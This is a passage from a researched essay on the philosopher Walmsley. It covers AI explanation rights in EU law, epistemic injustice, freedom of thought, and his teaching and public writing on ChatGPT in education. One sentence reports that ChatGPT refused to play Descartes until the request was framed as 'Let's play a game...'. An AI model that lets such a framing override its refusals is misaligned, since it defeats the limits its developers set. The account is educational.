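Walmsley quotes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as giving people a right both to an explanation of an automated decision and to challenge it. That wording comes from Recital 71, and recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not create rights. Article 22, which is binding, includes the rights to human intervention, to express one's view and to contest the decision, but not a right to an explanation. The text of the law had therefore already separated the right to challenge from the right to an explanation, much as Walmsley proposed.

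In 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, linked them again in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The assessment company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. She relied on Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

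The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can see which of her data it used and how. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, as with the prisoner who would have scored 25 with a job. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

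The ruling weakens Walmsley's case for contestability as a substitute for transparency, since the Court treats explanation as part of what makes a challenge possible. But the ruling requires less than full functional transparency, because a company can tell someone what would have changed her result without giving a complete account of the system.

Companies cannot easily avoid these duties by having an employee relay the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that under an earlier ruling, SCHUFA, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

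The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 86 entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions that seriously affect them. It is less clear when people will be able to use this right in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed the obligations for systems listed in Annex III, the list Article 86 relies on, from August 2026 to December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the exact date as 2 December 2027 and specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that wording it still applies from 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed sections, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

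### People as knowers

In *Computer says no*, a chapter for a book on feminist philosophy and technology, Walmsley (2023) discusses gender bias, including two topics from the earlier article, machine translation and CV screening. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", but Google Translate used to translate it as "he" in a sentence about a doctor and "she" in one about a nurse. Amazon built a recruitment tool from the CVs of past applicants, most of them men, and it marked down CVs that contained words relating to women. Both systems picked up the bias from their data, without any need for a sexist programmer. Google now offers both translations, and Amazon abandoned its tool.

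Walmsley analyses such problems using Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, the wronging of people in their capacity as knowers. *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Tech* (2022) argues that such wrongs matter even when their victims suffer no other harm. If the board relies on a score and gives no weight to a prisoner's account of himself, it might wrong him in this way even if it reaches the right decision.

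Fricker distinguishes two kinds of epistemic injustice. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word too little credibility. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to understand or communicate an experience because the shared concepts they need are missing. The usual example is a woman who suffered sexual harassment before there was a name for it.

In the earlier article, Walmsley found a risk of both in automated medical diagnosis. A patient might dismiss a doctor's opinion simply because the doctor is human, and a symptom checker's menus might leave patients no way to describe what they feel.

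The doctor fits Fricker's definition only in some versions of the story. If the patient trusts the software because it has a better record on this kind of illness, the doctor has lost some authority but has suffered no injustice. An honest mistake about that record would not be prejudice either. The patient is prejudiced if they would discount any human's view whatever the evidence. Even then, the case is far from the ones Fricker cares about most, in which prejudice about race, class or gender affects someone in many parts of life, because doctors do not usually face prejudice elsewhere for being human. Rodriguez is a better candidate for this kind of injustice, as is a patient whose report of pain a clinic ignores because the software found nothing, especially if people like them already struggle to be believed.

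The symptom checker has a similar problem. A patient may know exactly how to describe a pain but find no box for it. This is bad design, but it involves no gap in shared concepts. It becomes hermeneutical injustice if the designers had no concept of the symptom because medicine had long neglected the group that has it.

As a remedy, Walmsley suggests thinking of AI as a collaborator rather than a competitor. This helps in the doctor's case, since a patient who sees the software as the doctor's instrument doesn't have to choose between them. It helps less when a hiring tool marks women down, because a recruiter who collaborates with a biased tool still starts from a biased shortlist. *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* argues that debate about particular harmful systems has not yet brought the structural roots of the injustice into focus, and changing how people think about their software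 would not address those roots.

### Freedom of thought

Walmsley was also one of six authors, from law, philosophy, psychology, psychiatry and a civil liberties group, who responded to a 2021 United Nations report on freedom of thought. International law protects unexpressed thoughts absolutely, but lets states limit what people say and do. In *The right to freedom of thought*, O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) object that the report mostly treats thinking as happening inside the head. If the extended mind hypothesis is true, a phone or notebook can be part of someone's thinking, and searching or secretly altering it might violate the right. They hope that a better account of the right will help courts decide what counts as manipulation under the EU's Digital Services Act and its AI Act, then a draft. However, they are wary of alarm about mind-reading. One much-cited study inferred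 suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91% accuracy, but it tested only 17 patients and 17 controls.

The paper says it need not settle the metaphysics of the extended mind, which is less controversial as a claim about how to study thinking. That was Walmsley's position in 2008, but it is too weak for the legal argument, which needs the claim that Otto's notebook is part of his thought. Psychologists may need to study the notebook to understand how Otto remembers, but that gives the police no reason to leave it alone.

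Walmsley and the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones make that claim in *What is thought and what makes it free?* (2025). In *Your mind needs you!* (2025), McCarthy-Jones notes that courts could no longer read a diary if it counted as thought. The chapter therefore limits absolute protection to diaries, searches and the like that people use to govern themselves, and to conversations in which they think aloud together in search of the truth. Courts might find this limit hard to apply, because they would often have to read a diary to determine whether it was protected.

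## Teaching and writing for the public

Walmsley has taught fifteen modules at Cork since 2006, on subjects from logic to moral psychology, and has given lectures in other modules on the history of medicine, feminist philosophy and death. The department's handbooks for 2026–27 list him as its head. Don Ross, a philosopher of economics, held the post in 2024–25.

The module closest to his research is Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence, for third-year students. Its description quotes Aaron Sloman, who predicted in 1978 that philosophers ignorant of the main developments in AI could soon be accused of "professional incompetence". Walmsley thinks Sloman exaggerated only somewhat. According to University College Cork's *Third Year Philosophy*, half of the module treats AI as a branch of cognitive science and addresses the two questions of *Mind and Machine*, which is still the textbook. The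 other half is about ethics and covers responsibility, autonomy, bias and transparency. The textbook came out in 2012 and doesn't cover chatbots like ChatGPT, so students presumably learn about those from the readings he posts online.

Master's students take an advanced version. They attend the undergraduate lectures and also meet in six fortnightly discussion groups to examine a recent text on AI. University College Cork's *MA in Philosophy, Postgraduate Diploma in Philosophy Student Handbook* lists the assessment as a single 5,000-word essay. Students first submit a 300-word proposal and get feedback on it.

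He also teaches Reasoning and Argument, which is compulsory for second-year students who take 30 or more credits of philosophy. They learn to reconstruct arguments and test them, partly with truth tables. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for an argument's basic statements, which shows whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. His other second-year module covers how well theories of mind capture the private, first-person side of mental life, according to University College Cork's *Second Year Philosophy*. A third-year module on free will covers the main positions alongside theories of human nature, from dualism to psychoanalysis and neuroscience.

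The theses he has supervised range much more widely. An older staff page at University College Cork lists fourteen master's theses from 2007 to 2014. Some are close to his own work, including one on creativity and AI and another on how extended cognition relates to the dynamical approach. Others cover autism, the evolution of religious belief, and typography.

Several of Walmsley's research students have worked on Asian philosophy, which is not one of his specialities. One of them, Ira Greenberg, studied Buddhist conceptions of mind, and in 2012 Greenberg and Walmsley gave a plenary lecture in Bangkok on mind, death and supervenience (the idea that there can be no mental difference without a physical one). In May 2025 UCC Philosophy (2025) announced that David Walsh, whom Walmsley supervised with Adam Loughnane, had passed his doctoral examination. Walsh has written on the Japanese philosopher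 Nishida Kitarō and now helps teach the department's philosophy of science module.

### ChatGPT and the student essay

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and lecturers soon worried that students would use it to write their essays. In March 2023 Walmsley argued in an *Irish Examiner* article, *We shouldn't fear ChatGPT in education*, that universities should find ways for students to work with it. Walmsley (2023) made nearly the same case to readers of *The European Actuary* in *ChatGPT and the Philosophers*.

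Both articles begin with a bland, cheerful paragraph about the promise of language models, and at the end Walmsley reveals that ChatGPT wrote it. For the newspaper article, he had asked for an opening about ChatGPT, philosophy and educational assessment. The result credited ChatGPT with "significant contributions to the field of philosophy" but gave no examples. He says he is still inclined to side with its optimism.

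Walmsley compares his colleagues' fears to a complaint about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*. In that dialogue, Socrates retells an Egyptian king's warning that people who rely on written words will become forgetful and will seem wise without being so. ChatGPT is more unsettling than earlier inventions because philosophers have long treated language as the mark of intelligence. Walmsley points out that the talking machine Descartes ruled out now exists.

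Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with that of whether one could pass for a human in conversation. On Walmsley's reading, Turing thought that we can never be certain what goes on in another mind, but that good conversation is like the tip of an iceberg, a fairly reliable sign of much more below. Walmsley jokes that his students' essays work the same way. He can't check that they have understood the whole course, but 2,500 good words on a well-chosen question suggest that they have. If ChatGPT can "clearly pass" the Turing test, as he puts it, it might also pass university courses for students who cheat.

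The comparison raises a difficulty that he doesn't discuss. If a machine can converse and write essays without understanding, then neither is good evidence of understanding. Someone could reply that ChatGPT does understand the material. That would defend Turing's test but not the lecturer's, because the understanding would not be the student's. Essays were reliable evidence mainly because few students could get a good one without learning the material or paying someone who had.

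His answer is to set better questions. ChatGPT can write a passable essay when the task is to describe and explain some theory, but he thinks such tasks were always poor ones, because they reward the rote learning that Socrates feared. He describes two replacements:

- Students interview ChatGPT as if it were Descartes. It refused to impersonate him when asked directly, but would do so if the request began "Let's play a game...". Students question it about the nature of the mind, then criticise its answers using what they know from Descartes's texts.
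- Students run a Turing test on ChatGPT and judge its performance, drawing on Turing's 1950 paper and on what they have learned about how the system works.

Walmsley says less about why bans fail. He rejects playing "ostrich or cop", meaning ignoring ChatGPT or relying on honour codes and harsher penalties, and he warns actuaries that better detection software could start an arms race. His best reason, which he mentions in passing, is that ordinary plagiarism software doesn't detect essays written by ChatGPT. Penalties won't deter many people if lecturers seldom detect cheating and can't prove it.

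He was wrong that ChatGPT could clearly pass the Turing test in March 2023, at least if the test is the one Turing described, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published a test of this kind in 2025, with five-minute conversations. When they told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. With no persona, judges chose GPT-4o only 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA (23%), a 1960s chatbot that works largely by turning people's statements back into questions.

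The instructions evidently matter a lot, as Walmsley had found when he got ChatGPT to play Descartes. The result also shows a flaw in his second assignment. Students who use ChatGPT know it is a machine, so it can't fool them. They can still assess how humanlike its answers are, but a real test would need a person for ChatGPT to compete with and a judge who didn't know which was the machine.

The Turing test matters less for essays than Walmsley suggests, because a system can reveal in conversation that it is a machine and still write a good exam answer. In a footnote, he cites news reports that ChatGPT had passed business and law school exams, and these were better evidence for his colleagues' worry.

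As of late 2026, the assignments no longer make cheating difficult, because a language model can invent the interview with Descartes and write a competent critique of it. Walmsley claimed only that such tasks reduce the likelihood of cheating, and they may still do so, since students have less reason to cheat on work they enjoy.

Neither assignment appears in the module's current description. Half the marks still come from a 2,500-word essay. The other half came from an in-class test in *Third Year Philosophy* for 2023–24, and has come from a 90-minute written exam since 2024–25. The department, which Walmsley now heads, requires students to clear any use of ChatGPT with the lecturer and acknowledge it, or risk a finding of plagiarism. This mix of rules and in-person testing seems sensible, although it involves more policing than his articles would suggest. The master's module is more vulnerable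 to misuse of AI because the whole grade rests on an essay. The proposal gives Walmsley an early look at a student's ideas, but an AI model could write that too.

### The comparison with calculators

Walmsley reassures readers of the *Irish Examiner* that pocket calculators and spell-checkers did not ruin the maths and English of earlier generations. The evidence on calculators mostly supports him. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. In fourth grade, however, when children are nine or ten, sustained use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils.

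ChatGPT has not done as well. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without help from GPT-4.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version, giving hints designed by teachers | 127% higher | About the same |

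Students with the ordinary chatbot did better while they had it, but worse after losing access. The tutor version largely removed this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised alone.

A smaller experiment, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, is closer to Walmsley's own subject. They asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote from their own essay, compared with 2 of the 18 who had worked unaided. The groups are too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the gap is wide, and it bears directly on the iceberg because the ChatGPT group had trouble remembering even the tip, the essay itself.

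A likely reason for the difference is that a calculator takes over only one step of a problem. A pupil who wants to know how much paint a room needs still has to decide what to multiply. ChatGPT takes the whole question and returns a finished answer, so the student can skip the step the exercise was meant to practise. The skills also differ in importance. Few adults miss long division, and though Socrates was probably right that writing would weaken memory, a society that writes things down can accept that fewer people memorise epic poems. But working out an argument is most of what a philosophy student comes to university to learn.

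The comparison is therefore too comforting, although this doesn't count much against the assignments. In both experiments the harm came when people let the chatbot do the work. Walmsley's students had to find fault with what it produced, which they could not do well without knowing the texts. Bastani's results support Walmsley's broader view that whether the tool helps depends on how the task is designed. But he has no comparison between students who did his assignments and students who wrote ordinary essays.

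### Assuming the worst about other people

Walmsley has run experiments himself, on how people judge each other's motives. A neighbour who plays loud music, for example, might mean to entertain you or to annoy you. *Why do we assume the worst about other people's motives?*, a 2020 article he wrote with O'Madagain for RTÉ Brainstorm, the Irish broadcaster's site for academics, starts from "Hanlon's Razor", the maxim that one should not attribute to malice what stupidity can explain. They argue that people need the reminder because bad things affect our emotions and attention much more strongly than good ones.

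Walmsley and O'Madagain published the research behind the article in *Psychological Science* the same year, under the title *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*. They gave participants short fictional stories and asked what the main character would do. In the first experiment, 323 people took part. They expected characters to act on their worst motive and to choose a worse course of action than the participants themselves would prefer.

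The second experiment, with 967 people, was a preregistered replication, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan in advance. It used a wider range of stories. People again expected the worst motive to win in the original stories, but not in the new ones. The gap between what participants expected of others and what they would do themselves appeared again.

That gap is the more secure finding but the harder one to interpret. Calling the bias a fallacy implies that people are making a mistake, and there is no fact about what a fictional character would really have done. The comparison with the participants' own choices helps, because if most people say they would take the decent option and most expect others not to, they must be wrong about either others or themselves. They might be wrong about themselves. Psychologists have often found that people rate their own conduct as better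 than average, and someone who judged others realistically but overrated himself would give the same answers.

### Actuaries, radio and colour-blindness

Walmsley wrote for actuaries before ChatGPT was released. *The Actuary* published his "Crystal Clear: AI and Transparency" in March 2020, the same year as his journal article on transparency, and "Thinking Machines" in July 2021. He also wrote the 2017 entry on recent work in AI for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. In April 2023, a few weeks after the ChatGPT articles, he discussed deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images made with AI) on the Cork radio station 96FM. That July he appeared on Danny Forde's podcast *Out Standing in a Field*.

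Walmsley has also spoken and written about the philosophy of science for general audiences. He gave talks to the Cork Astronomy Club on how we know that our theories are true, in 2009, and on explanation, in 2011. In 2016 he contributed a chapter on "explanatory regress", in which every answer to "why?" invites another "why?", to a book about the comedian Louis C.K. One way to stop the regress is to accept that there are brute facts, which have no explanation. He gave a talk in Dublin the same year called "In Defence of Brute Facts".

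Walmsley is red-green colour-blind, and in 2021 he wrote "What is it like to be colour blind?" for RTÉ Brainstorm, which made a video on the subject the following year. The title recalls Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", which argued that an objective account of a creature's brain and behaviour leaves out what experience is like for that creature. In February 2022 *The Times* ran a story on the trouble colour-blind rugby fans would have when Ireland, who play in green, met Wales, who play in red. Walmsley lists the story among his media appearances.

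The next year UCC began lending EnChroma glasses for people with colour vision deficiency. The Echo's *UCC students and staff to have access to colour blindness eyewear* reports that staff and students can borrow them from the university library, and that the scheme includes guidance on adapting teaching materials. The guidance may matter more than the glasses, since a lecturer who labels the lines on a graph helps every colour-blind student, including those who have never been diagnosed.
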